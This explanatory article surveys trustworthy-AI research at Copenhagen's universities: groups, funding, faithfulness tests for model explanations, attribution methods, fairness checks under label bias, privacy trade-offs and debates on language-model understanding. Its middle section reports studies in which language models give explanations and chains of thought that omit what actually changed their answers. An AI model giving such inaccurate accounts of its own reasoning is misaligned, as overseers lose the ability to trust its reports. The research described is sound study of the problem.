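# Trustworthy-AI research at Copenhagen's universities

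## Which Copenhagen groups study trustworthy AI, and what do they mean by it?

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that meets demands such as explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability. The term is used mostly where software helps decide something that matters to people, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a welfare payment. Three universities in and around Copenhagen have research groups on the subject: the University of Copenhagen (UCPH), the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU). The groups overlap considerably because the people who run laboratories at the three universities also run parts of Denmark's national AI centres.

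### The basic terms

Much of the Copenhagen work concerns language models, the neural networks at the core of chatbots and AI agents. Developers train these models to predict text instead of writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the predictions are good, but inspecting those weights reveals almost nothing about why a model gave a particular answer.

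Explainability means people can find out why a system gave its answer. Fairness means a system does not serve or judge some groups worse than others without good reason. A system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone tampers with them. Privacy limits what others can learn about the people whose data went into the system. Accountability means an identifiable person or body answers for what the system does and keeps the records an outsider would need to check it.

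Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI, including loss of human control over advanced systems. Both overlap with trustworthy AI, since people worried about losing control of a system also want it to be robust and explainable. But a team could make a hospital's triage model fair, private and well documented without addressing whether a far more capable system would do what its developers wanted.

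### The groups

At UCPH, Isabelle Augenstein heads CopeNLU (Copenhagen Natural Language Understanding), a group in the computer science department, DIKU. Its interests include misinformation detection and explainable AI, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Natural Language Understanding*. Automated fact checking combines the two. A fact-checking model compares a claim with documents and returns a verdict, but if nobody can tell how the model reached that verdict, users cannot tell when to trust it. The usual remedy is to highlight the passages that support the verdict. A project entry on explainable fact checking in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, describes highlighting as "a good first step" but insufficient, because it doesn't show how the model combined the claim, the evidence and its background knowledge.

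Pepa Atanasova, an assistant professor who works with Augenstein, studies this missing part. According to *Pepa Atanasova*, a speaker profile from the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren, her subject is how fact-checking models store knowledge in their parameters and use outside evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a model might return the right verdict from a fact in its training data, without using the evidence it shows the user.

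DIKU also houses the Trustworthy AI Lab, whose contact is Boris Düdder. The lab studies whole applications in their setting more than single models. It works with the international network behind Z-Inspection, a method for assessing whether an organisation's AI system is ethically acceptable and backed by evidence. The University of Copenhagen's *Trustworthy AI Lab* lists a clinical researcher and a guest researcher from the law faculty among the lab's fellows. The lab also offers workshops to healthcare professionals, companies and citizens.

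Anders Søgaard, a professor of natural language processing, leads the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (CPAI) in UCPH's Department of Communication. The Carlsberg Foundation's *CPAI* (2022) records a grant to Søgaard of just over DKK 15 million, and the centre held its launch event on 3 September 2025 (PhilPeople, *Upcoming events*). According to the grant summary, computer scientists can borrow from philosophers' long-running debates about fairness, transparency and privacy, while AI can serve as a "litmus test" for philosophers' theories, presumably because a programmer cannot build a theory of fairness into software until somebody has made it precise. The centre also studies what counts as an explanation and what it means for a model to represent something (CPAI, *About the center*). Søgaard's arguments about meaning in language models belong to this line of work. In October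 2026 the centre also held a workshop on critical AI safety, the study of AI safety itself as a field.

The DTU researchers approach trustworthy AI through statistics and medical images. Aasa Feragen, a professor at the department DTU Compute, works on machine learning for healthcare and how it can go wrong. Her speaker profile at Ingeniøren, *Aasa Feragen*, lists the tools for responsible AI among the things that need checking, "many of which are essentially AI systems of their own". A hospital that buys an explanation tool to check its diagnostic model therefore has two systems that can fail. Feragen's RespUncible project, which has about DKK 11 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, addresses this problem.

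Lars Kai Hansen, who researches explainable AI, heads DTU Compute's Section for Cognitive Systems. The section's members write in DTU Compute's *Section for Cognitive Systems* that they developed the first explainability tools for machine learning on brain scans. Søren Hauberg, a professor in the same section, uses geometry to build models that estimate their own uncertainty. On his DTU Compute page, Hauberg described a March 2025 preprint in which his group applied an uncertainty score to a generative model of skin images and found that the uncertainty correlated with bias in the training data. If that correlation holds in other settings, uncertainty estimates could also help detect fairness problems.

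Trustworthy-AI research at ITU focuses on data and testing. Veronika Cheplygina leads PURRlab, which describes itself as a group for trustworthy machine learning in medical imaging "with a focus on datasets". Its members study how similar medical datasets are, how to learn from few labelled images, and how researchers in the field work. Anna Rogers analyses and evaluates large language models. According to the European Commission's *Anna Rogers*, she also contributed to the Responsible NLP Checklist, part of her field's effort to regulate itself, and to some of the earliest work on data governance for language models.

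### The shared centres and their money

The largest joint body is the Pioneer Centre for AI, which opened at the end of 2021 with DIKU as its host. Serge Belongie, formerly a computer science professor at Cornell University, directs it. UCPH, DTU, ITU and the universities of Aarhus and Aalborg run it together. The Ministry of Higher Education and Science initiated the centre with the Danish National Research Foundation and the Carlsberg, Lundbeck, Novo Nordisk and Villum foundations, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI marks its official opening*. The university's *Pioneer Centre for AI* puts the grant at DKK 352.4 million (about €47 million). The Danish National Research Foundation's *Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* gives the grant period as 2021 to 2034, so the five universities share roughly DKK 27 million a year.

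The centre divides its research into seven "collaboratories", each led by two or three researchers from the participating universities. Feragen co-leads the one on causality and explainability, Augenstein the one on speech and language, and Hansen the one on signals and decoding. The centre's official purpose is fundamental research on AI in general, and trustworthy AI is one programme within it.

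The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, CAISA, has a different job. It studies how a democracy should develop and govern AI, and it advises those who have to decide. Rebecca Adler-Nissen, a political scientist at UCPH, heads it, with Thomas B. Moeslund of Aalborg University as deputy. Belongie, Rogers and Søgaard are among its chief researchers. The centre opened on 9 May 2025. For its first three years it has DKK 20 million from the state's digitalisation funds and DKK 30 million from the research reserve, a pot that political parties divide up each year, according to the University of Copenhagen's *New national centre to strengthen responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2025). (The University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen* has the total at DKK 50.7 million.)

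CAISA received almost as much again in November 2025, when the University of Copenhagen's *CAISA receives large-scale funding for collaboration on infrastructure and research* (2025) announced DKK 45 million for a joint project with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. Part of the project is infrastructure that will let researchers train large models on Danish register data in a secure environment. Researchers will also explore a platform for checking that algorithms used in Denmark meet basic requirements such as equal treatment and transparency, and will investigate how to keep the algorithms working properly after an authority starts using them.

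UCPH also has its own programme. In August 2026 it announced DKK 110 million over three years and a new vice-rector post for AI, formally "deputy prorector", which the anthropologist Morten Axel Pedersen took up on 1 September. B.T.'s *KU ansætter viceprorektor i kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported the appointment and the sum. The annual amount is larger than the Pioneer Centre's grant, but not all of it is for research on trustworthy AI. The University Post's *Here is UCPH's new deputy prorector for AI* gives two objectives. One is to settle when the university should and should not use AI in research, teaching and administration. The other is to study AI's effects on society, including questions of ethics and regulation. The spending it lists, on an AI office, a task force, AI labs that help researchers with their projects, and a stronger IT department, mostly serves the first objective.

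### Why health care, public services and Danish

Many of the projects concern hospitals, public authorities or the Danish language. The funders and centres give some of the reasons in their own statements.

Health is the clearest priority for these groups and their funders. The Pioneer Centre lists "Biotech, Life, and Health Sciences" first among the ten societal challenges it works on. *Responsibly Uncertain*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's summary of Feragen's RespUncible grant, names medical imaging as one of the "increasingly critical societal functions" in which explanations and fairness methods will have to work, and predicts that the EU's AI Act will spread such methods widely. The foundation also supports Cheplygina's lab and several projects in Hansen's section. Its interest in medicine is unsurprising, since it controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The state also funds health research,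 though in smaller amounts. NRU's *Bias and fairness in medicine* describes a DKK 2.6 million grant to Feragen from the Independent Research Fund Denmark for algorithms that diagnose patients and predict treatment without bias.

The government is behind the push for trustworthy AI in public services, and its wording is mostly about getting AI into use, with responsibility as a condition. The aim of the AI strategy behind CAISA, as quoted in the University Post, is for Denmark to lead in responsible use, "particularly in terms of improving welfare, making the public sector more efficient". Adler-Nissen's example is a public chatbot that should answer citizens equally well whatever their age, gender or region, and whether or not they have dyslexia. This fairness requirement is quite demanding, since somebody would have to test the chatbot separately on each of those groups. UCPH researchers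 had already begun studying error and accountability in public authorities' digitised decisions through the ERRATUM project, which ran under Christina Lioma from 2022 to 2025.

Danish Foundation Models, a project by the Alexandra Institute and three universities, including UCPH, builds openly available language models for Danish and tests them in public administration, education and health care. The Ministry of Digital Affairs gave it DKK 30.7 million. The University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million* reports that Denmark will not compete directly with Google or OpenAI and has chosen to pool its resources on well-defined tasks. Desmond Elliott, who co-leads the project from DIKU, wants fully documented models that comply with the AI Act and European data-protection law. The linguist Bolette Sandford Pedersen says the team will also test the models'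 knowledge of Danish language and culture. She also leads a Nordic-Baltic project on adapting large models to the region's languages and societies, according to the Independent Research Fund Denmark's *Strong Danish participation in new Nordic-Baltic AI research projects under NordForsk*.

These sources are all grant summaries and press releases, which people write to justify spending. They are good evidence of what funders would pay for, but weaker evidence of why a researcher chose a particular problem. Much of the Copenhagen work, including CopeNLU's fact checking and most of CPAI's philosophy, fits none of the three areas.

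### Five words without agreed definitions

The definitions near the start of this section are working definitions, and the directors of the Pioneer Centre for AI's Trustworthy AI programme do not think the field has better ones. The directors are Sneha Das of DTU, Atanasova of UCPH and Rune Nyrup of Aarhus University. According to the programme's description on the centre's website, there is "little agreement within the research and innovation community" on the technical definition of the five dimensions (explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability) or on how to put them into practice. Ten of the 16 researchers on the programme's page work at the three Copenhagen universities, including Augenstein, Feragen, Düdder and Cheplygina.

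Other bodies use different lists. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* reproduces the seven requirements set out by the European Commission's expert group on AI. These include human oversight and environmental and societal wellbeing, neither of which is among the Pioneer Centre's five dimensions. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a health care guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, has six principles. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, they include usability and universality, but privacy is not a separate principle. *FUTURE-AI* also places documentation of where data came from under traceability, as a matter of accountability, while many writers would put it under explainability.

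Even if the groups agreed on terms such as "fairness", engineers would still have to decide what to compute. For example, a model might estimate patients' risk of a disease. One doctor may call it fair if it misses the same share of sick women as of sick men. Another may want about 20% of the women and 20% of the men with a risk score of 20% to turn out to be ill. Both definitions are reasonable, but a model can meet one and fail the other.

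The programme planned three workshops to bring people together, and the first, on 3 March 2026, was open to anyone in the field. Pioneer Centre for AI's *Mapping the Trustworthy AI Landscape* (2026) lists nine short talks, which show how broadly "trustworthy AI" is used. Nirupam Gupta of UCPH spoke on "Byzantine generals" in machine learning, the problem of getting a sound result when some participants in a computation send false information. Theresia Veronika Rampisela, also of UCPH, asked whether anyone can trust the usual fairness evaluations of recommender systems. Mattes Ruckdeschel of ITU asked who owns the future of AI.

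The directors want these meetings to produce a "living repository" of Danish and Nordic expertise and a shared definition of trustworthy AI across domains, which they intend to publish as a report or white paper. They then hope to form Nordic consortia and apply for money from the EU's Horizon Europe programme and Innovation Fund Denmark.

The programme also studies whether the requirements differ between domains, whether unified metrics are possible, and what the trade-offs between dimensions are. The shared definition depends on the answers. If a hospital and a tax office need different things from an explanation, a single definition will have to be very general, and each domain will still need its own tests.

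## How reliable are the tools for explaining AI and making it fair?

Aasa Feragen's RespUncible project at DTU is based on the premise that researchers rarely check whether explanation and fairness methods are reliable. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the project will show how such methods fail and look for links between those failures and a model's uncertainty. If explanations tend to be wrong when a model's uncertainty is high, users could use an uncertainty estimate to decide when to ignore an explanation.

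Other Copenhagen researchers have found failures in written explanations, in attributions and in fairness checks, as well as conflicts between the goals themselves.

### Explanations in words

A language model can give a justification in fluent English that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the answer. Researchers can't read this from the model's weights, so they change something and observe the effect on the answer and the explanation.

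Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, proposed two tests of this kind. The counterfactual test inserts words that change the model's answer and checks whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, a model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit implied, contradicted or left open the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the description left the statement open. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to contradiction, but the explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it didn't mention "blue".

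The researchers ran the test on T5-base, a small language model from 2020, with four training setups and three datasets. The worst result was on a set of common-sense questions, where insertions changed the answer to 67% of the questions. In 88% of those cases the explanation left out the inserted words, so the test found unfaithful explanations for 59% of all questions. For the worst setups on the other two datasets, the figures were 37% and 52%. One researcher also read 800 test cases and found no explanations that paraphrased the inserted words.

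The input reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons in a model's explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should give the same answer. In one case, a model's explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers then gave it only the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and it classified the first as implying the second. Between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test on a common-sense dataset. On the sentence-pair dataset, 8% to 10% failed according to the paper's table, but up to 14% according to its text.

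The researchers stress that these figures are not estimates of how often explanations are unfaithful in general, because they searched for insertions that would expose a problem, trying several words in several places. They also assumed that the inserted word was the reason for the new answer. It might instead have shifted the model's focus to another part of the text, which they thought would be rare but didn't investigate.

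Models newer than T5-base also fail the counterfactual test. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, applied it to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When an inserted word changed the answer, the explanation omitted that word 54.81% of the time on average. They then gave each model a list of the five input words that mattered most to its answer and had it revise its explanation three times. The best method of choosing those words lowered the rate to 36.02%, and having the model choose them itself lowered it to 37.23%.

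In *When Explanations Lie*, the slides for a talk, Atanasova summarizes the improved result as "more than 1 in 3 explanations are misleading". That is too strong, because the 36% covers only cases where a single inserted word changed the answer. The feedback is a list of important words, and the test checks whether one important word appears, so a model could also improve its score by mentioning more words without describing its reasoning any better. Longer explanations did tend to pass more often, but length can't account for all of the improvement, because free-form criticism produced much longer explanations and a smaller improvement.

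Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined whether different tests of a chain of thought's faithfulness measure the same thing. Some tests cut the reasoning short, add a mistake or replace it with dots, which should change the answer if the chain of thought is faithful. Paraphrasing the reasoning should leave the answer unchanged. Another test makes the model "unlearn" the knowledge behind one step and checks whether the answer changes.

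The researchers trained three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to do better on one test and then scored them on the others. If the tests all measured faithfulness, a gain on one should bring gains on the rest. Among the tampering tests, training for one improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. That is better than chance, but poor agreement for tests that supposedly measure the same property. Training for the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests more reliably, in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 comparisons.

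The unlearning test may partly measure damage from the unlearning itself. Sun (2026), in the UCPH doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, cites recent work in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make the more basic objection that tests that only compare a model's outputs can show whether the model is consistent with itself, but not whether the same internal computation produced the answer and the explanation. Sun treats the question as open because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to compare with the explanation.

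So we learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a word changes the answer and the explanation omits it, the explanation is probably flawed, but an explanation that includes the word may still leave out everything else that mattered. This also limits what alignment researchers can conclude from reading a model's reasoning.

Highlighting parts of the input avoids some of these difficulties because researchers can delete the highlighted words and measure the effect. But Sun found that highlights can score well on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a model used the documents it was given. In a user study in the thesis, people checking a model's verdicts generally considered the evidence itself the most reliable source.

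The thesis reviews so many tests that RespUncible's premise no longer quite holds for language models. Researchers test explanations fairly often, but they don't have a conclusive test.

### Attributions that point at noise

An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. In medical imaging, it usually appears as a heat map over the scan. A doctor who sees a bright region will naturally assume that it is related to the disease, but this can be wrong even when the model is excellent.

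A model with two inputs is enough to show why. Suppose the first input contains the signal s plus some noise d, and the second contains only the noise:

x₁ = s + d  
x₂ = d

The signal and the noise are independent, and each has variance 1. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second input, x₂, from the first, which gives the inputs the weights (1, −1). Reading these weights as importance would make the two inputs seem equally important, even though x₂ contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel noise in other inputs.

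For linear models there is a known correction, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. The variance of x₁ is 2, the variance of x₂ is 1, and the covariance between them is 1. The calculation is:

[[2, 1], [1, 1]] × (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The result measures how strongly each input varies with the model's output. Only the first input varies with the recovered signal, so the second gets zero.

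*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this correction to models that no single set of weights can describe. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with one case, such as one patient's scan, and fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to that case. Popular tools such as LIME already do this, and LIME presents the resulting weights as the explanation. PatternLocal then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those that resemble the case, and measures how each input varies with the simple model's output. It uses that output instead of the true diagnosis because the aim is to explain the complex model, which may be wrong.

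The researchers illustrate this with three inputs, where the label depends on how two signals combine and the third input is pure noise. LIME and two other common methods gave the noise input substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The paper derives that PatternLocal scores the noise input at exactly zero in any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike. This claim seems too strong, because the derivation uses the correlations in the data as a whole. In a very small neighbourhood those correlations nearly vanish and PatternLocal returns roughly the same weights as LIME, so the neighbourhood has to be wide enough for the shared noise to show up.

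The main benchmark had 40,000 artificial images per dataset, each with simple block shapes hidden in noise, so the researchers knew which pixels carried the information. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the label depended on a combination of shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. In the hardest setting, with moving shapes and correlated noise, it did about as well as or worse than two edge-detection filters, which don't use the model at all. But the filters benefit from the shapes' sharp outlines, and they failed in the examples shown from a second benchmark, which used brain scans with artificial lesions.

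A bigger worry for practical use is that the researchers tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital has no such answers for real scans and would have to choose the settings some other way. PatternLocal also needs representative training data and images that line up with one another, as standardised medical scans often do and holiday photographs don't. Gjølbye and colleagues themselves call heat maps "suggestive rather than definitive".

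*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), which Haufe co-wrote, argues that attributions that highlight suppressors can't help an expert judge whether a model is sound, because the expert has no reason to expect those inputs. This is a good argument if the expert wants to learn about the disease, but a weaker one if the question is how the model behaves. In the two-input example, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, so a broken noise sensor would ruin the prediction even though its corrected attribution is zero. By the logic of the counterfactual test, an explanation that omits x₂ is unfaithful. An engineer looking for weak points would want the original weights (1, −1), while a doctor looking for signs of disease would want (1, 0).

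### Fairness checks against flawed records

A fairness check compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. It can give the wrong result if the records are too few or inaccurate.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, a DTU and UCPH collaboration that includes Feragen, argue that a risk score is fair if it is equally informative about every group. One requirement is similar calibration across groups. Perfect calibration means that for every score r and group g:

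P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r

Here Y = 1 means that the person is ill, R is the risk score and G is the group, so a score has to mean the same for women as for men. The score must also separate the ill from the healthy about equally well in each group. Otherwise, a model could give every woman the average risk for women and be perfectly calibrated, even though the score wouldn't show how her risk differs from other women's.

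Petersen and colleagues also point out that a calibrated model can sometimes have equal error rates across groups, even in realistic cases, contrary to a common belief. But when illness is more common in one group, a calibrated model can't give both groups the same spread of scores among ill people and also among healthy people.

Small groups make fairness hard to measure. The researchers trained a model on 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia to predict who would reoffend, and compared 41 overlapping groups. They could draw almost no reliable conclusions about the model's fairness because the test groups were too small. Standard measures of calibration error also tend to give higher errors for smaller groups even when the calibration is equally good, so a model could appear to serve a minority badly just because the group is small. The researchers propose a corrected measure that reduces this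 effect.

The second case study had more data and found real differences between groups. It predicted depression from national registers, with about 240,000 people for training and as many again for validation and testing. Given one random person with depression and one without, the model ranked the person with depression higher 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the group, compared with 50% for guessing. People in groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so they are likely to miss out if a health service offers help to the highest scorers first.

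More data doesn't help if the records contain label bias, meaning systematic error in the outcomes a model learns from. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are ill. Doctors diagnose all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B. A model trained on these records using only group membership gives everyone in A a risk of 20% and everyone in B a risk of 10%. The check finds 100 recorded cases among the 1,000 people with a score of 10%, so the model passes even though its estimate for group B is half the true risk.

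The check can even lead a developer in the wrong direction. Suppose the model can't tell the groups apart and gives everyone a risk score of 15%. It underestimates both groups by the same amount, which is arguably fairer. But compared with the records, it seems to overestimate the risk in group B, so a developer who tries to correct this will lower B's score to 10%.

Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, like most others in use, "can hide arbitrary degrees of unfairness" if the data are biased. They add that such bias is often undetectable without deep knowledge of the field or new data. In the invented example, further analysis of the same records would not reveal the missing diagnoses, but carefully re-examining a random sample from both groups would.

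Later work, not all of it from Copenhagen, measures how much harm label bias does. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy before training. When the model could not easily tell from the images which group a patient belonged to, accuracy did not fall significantly. The model could learn what the disease looked like from the correctly labelled group and apply that to everyone. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy for the under-diagnosed group fell further.

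*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studies models that outline structures in medical images. It compares "gold standard" outlines with "silver standard" ones whose errors vary systematically with patients' age. Testing a model against the silver outlines misstated the gap between age groups, which the paper calls the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the silver outlines widened the gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites a related study by Linus Juni, Feragen and Aditya Parikh on how automated labels confound fairness audits of neck-spine images.

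### Privacy against traceability

Even if each tool worked, a developer might not be able to use them all at once. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) examined this problem for multilingual language models.

Their privacy requirement is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training example can change what a model outputs:

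P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S]

D and D′ are training sets that differ by one example, M is the randomised model, and S is any set of possible outputs. At ε = 0, the example makes no difference. At ε = 0.1, it can raise the probability of an output by at most about 11%. At ε = 8, it can multiply that probability by up to about 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee by itself.

Some researchers want to explain an output by tracing it to the few training examples that influenced it most. The standard measure of an example's influence is how much the output changes when the model is retrained without it. Tracing needs this change to be visible, but privacy protection limits it. Suppose an output has a probability of 50% with a certain example in the training data and 40% without it. The ratio is 1.25, so the privacy parameter ε must be at least 0.22. With ε = 0.1, removing the example could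 lower the probability only to about 45%.

Rust and Søgaard's first theorem states that a model becomes less traceable as it becomes more private, and vice versa. The proof supports a slightly narrower claim, because their definition of traceability measures how far the most influential example stands out from the rest, whereas privacy limits how much influence any example has. With ε = 0.1, one example could still lower the probability by 4 percentage points while every other example lowered it by 0.04 points, so the first would stand out by a factor of 100. In practice the conflict remains serious, since tiny effects are hard to detect amid the randomness of training.

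Privacy and fairness between languages are compatible, at least in theory. A model is fair in this sense if its average error is the same in every language. Rust and Søgaard's second theorem concerns a model trained on the same sentences in many languages that represents every translation of a sentence identically. The model is private because removing the Danish version of a sentence changes nothing, since the other versions have the same effect on it. It is also fair, because it performs equally well in all the languages. They acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Even when they do, an attacker may still extract a social security number that appears in every translation, but can't tell which language it leaked from.

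Their experiments used XLM-R Base, a model with about 277 million parameters, on grammatical tagging and on judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained it in seven languages and tested it in others, at several levels of privacy. They could get any two of strong privacy, high accuracy and similar representations across languages, but not all three. At the strictest privacy setting, ε = 1, they could not get the model to do much better than guessing on the sentence task. According to their theory, a model can have all three, but how to train one is an open problem. Tracing was harder in the models whose representations were most alike across languages, so a developer who solved that problem would probably have to give up on tracing.

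The definition of fairness also matters. Rust and Søgaard set calibration aside because they consider equal performance more relevant to ordinary language tasks. Petersen and colleagues, writing the same year, treat calibration as central. A model that makes as many errors in Danish as in Turkish, but is overconfident only in Turkish, would be fair by the first definition but not by the second.

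## Do language models understand what they say?

Researchers who test explanations for faithfulness want to know whether a model's words match its computation. Anders Søgaard asks the more basic question of whether those words mean anything. He thinks they do, and has defended this view since 2022 in philosophy journals and at a computer science conference.

Søgaard is also a poet. He graduated from the Danish writers' school Forfatterskolen in 2002, has a PhD in language technology and has been a professor at UCPH's computer science department since 2018, according to Boye's *At turde trække på skuldrene* (2026), an interview in the newspaper Weekendavisen.

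### The octopus and the radio

Søgaard's argument relies on distinguishing two kinds of meaning. Inferential semantics is a word's relations to other words, which people use when they infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle. Referential semantics is a word's connection to things in the world, which people use when they point out a car in the street. The dispute is mostly about reference, since many sceptics accept that models learn relations between words.

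In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a well-known story about an octopus to argue that language models can't know what words refer to. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting what each person will say, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It has never seen a rope or a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't know what those words refer to. They also gave a stricter version, in which a model learns from English text and many unlabelled photos, but nothing connects the two. If someone asks how many dogs in a photo are jumping, the model should have no way to answer.

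Søgaard replied in 2023, identifying four supposed requirements for understanding in the octopus argument and rejecting three. He argued that awareness is unnecessary because some experiments suggest that people process words they haven't consciously noticed. Social interaction was necessary for language to arise, he wrote, but a person can learn a language from books or television. He also argued that passing as human in conversation is the wrong test. One of Bender and Koller's examples is giving advice on building a coconut catapult, which takes experience with catapults that many English speakers lack. He accepted the fourth requirement, grounding, which means that words must connect to things or to representations of things, but he thinks a model can achieve it from text alone.

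His reasoning starts from how a language model represents words. Each word is a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates, and words that people use in similar contexts end up close together. People everywhere talk about roughly the same world, so the pattern of distances should be similar across languages. It is similar enough that programs can learn to translate without seeing any translated sentences. If the pattern also resembles the one that vision produces, a system could align the two and match words to things.

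Søgaard illustrates this with a radio that has a one-pixel camera. The radio learns from years of talk shows that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts and "yellow" and "turquoise" in slightly different ones, until its map of colour words has the same shape as the camera's map of colours. He concludes that the radio could then match words to colours without help, unless the colour words are all equally far apart. The condition needs to be a bit stricter, because any symmetry in the distances allows more than one match. If there were only three colours, and red was exactly as far from blue as from yellow, swapping "blue" and "yellow" would leave every distance unchanged.

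### Laying pictures over words

Søgaard and three colleagues tested how alike the two patterns are. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, took image vectors from vision models and word vectors from language models, and looked for the rotation that best lines them up:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I

Each row of X is the vector for a concept's images, and the same row of Y is the vector for its name. The condition on W allows only rotations and reflections, so W can't stretch or bend the pattern of vectors. An exact solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

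Two dimensions are enough to see how the test works. Suppose cat images have the vector (1, 0) and the word "cat" has (0, 1). Dog images are at (0.8, 0.6) and the word "dog" is at (−0.6, 0.8). A rotation by 90 degrees fits both pairs exactly:

W = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so (x, y) becomes (−y, x)

Wolf images, which were not used to find W, are at (0.6, 0.8), and the rotation takes them to (−0.8, 0.6). The prediction is correct if the nearest word to that point is "wolf". This happens only if "wolf" is closer to "dog" than to "cat" in the text, as it is in the images. If the language model had put "wolf" at (0.6, 0.8), on the other side of "cat", the prediction would be off by 90 degrees.

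The radio could use the same numbers to match words to images without being given any pairs. The cosine similarity is 0.8 between cat and dog images, 0.96 between dog and wolf, and 0.6 between cat and wolf. If three words have the same three similarities, there is only one way to match them to the images.

The test used 14 vision models and 14 language models, the latter from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families. For each concept, the researchers averaged the vectors of its images and, separately, those of its name across Wikipedia sentences. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the concepts, then used the other 30% to test whether it matched each image vector to the right name among 79,059 candidates.

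The best pair of models, ResNet152 and OPT-30B, put the right word among the 100 nearest for 64.1% of the concepts, compared with about 0.15% by chance and 0.6% for a baseline using only word length and frequency. The nearest word was the right one for about one concept in 20. Li and colleagues give two different figures for the ten nearest words, one in five and one in three. Larger language models did better, with no sign of levelling off.

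ResNet learns from images that people have sorted into categories, so its results may partly reflect human classification. MAE, a vision model that learns without labels, is less affected by this problem. It still scored between 54% and 57% with the same language model, depending on how varied a concept's images were.

But being among the 100 nearest words is a loose standard. The neighbours of one image class, the royal palm, include "palazzo", "palatinate", "paladins" and "palmtop". These words share little with "palm" except letters, so part of the geometry seems to reflect spelling. The models also did much worse on ambiguous words. The best pair of models scored 57.2% on names with one meaning and 25.4% on names with four or more.

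The bigger problem is that fitting the rotation takes labelled pairs. As few as 297 gave results well above chance, but the octopus has none. Li and colleagues tried several algorithms that don't need pairs, and none worked. They showed that the two patterns are alike, which is surprising, but people still had to make the first connections.

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) later matched images and words without paired examples in many cases, partly by searching for sets of concepts where a match was likely. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that such results come from restricted datasets and don't scale to realistic ones. The stricter octopus argument therefore has a counterexample, but a small one.

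### Newer tests of the shared pattern

Søgaard's claim is now part of a wider debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they grow, whatever kind of data they learn from. Most of the newer studies compare neighbourhoods instead of fitting a rotation, so they test the same idea without repeating Li and colleagues' experiment.

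Koepke and colleagues took images with captions and compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The two lists shared 1.35 members on average when there were 1,024 pairs to choose from, but only 0.08 when there were 15 million. Lists from two models of the same kind continued to overlap as the data grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They also found that the benefit of stronger language models levels off.

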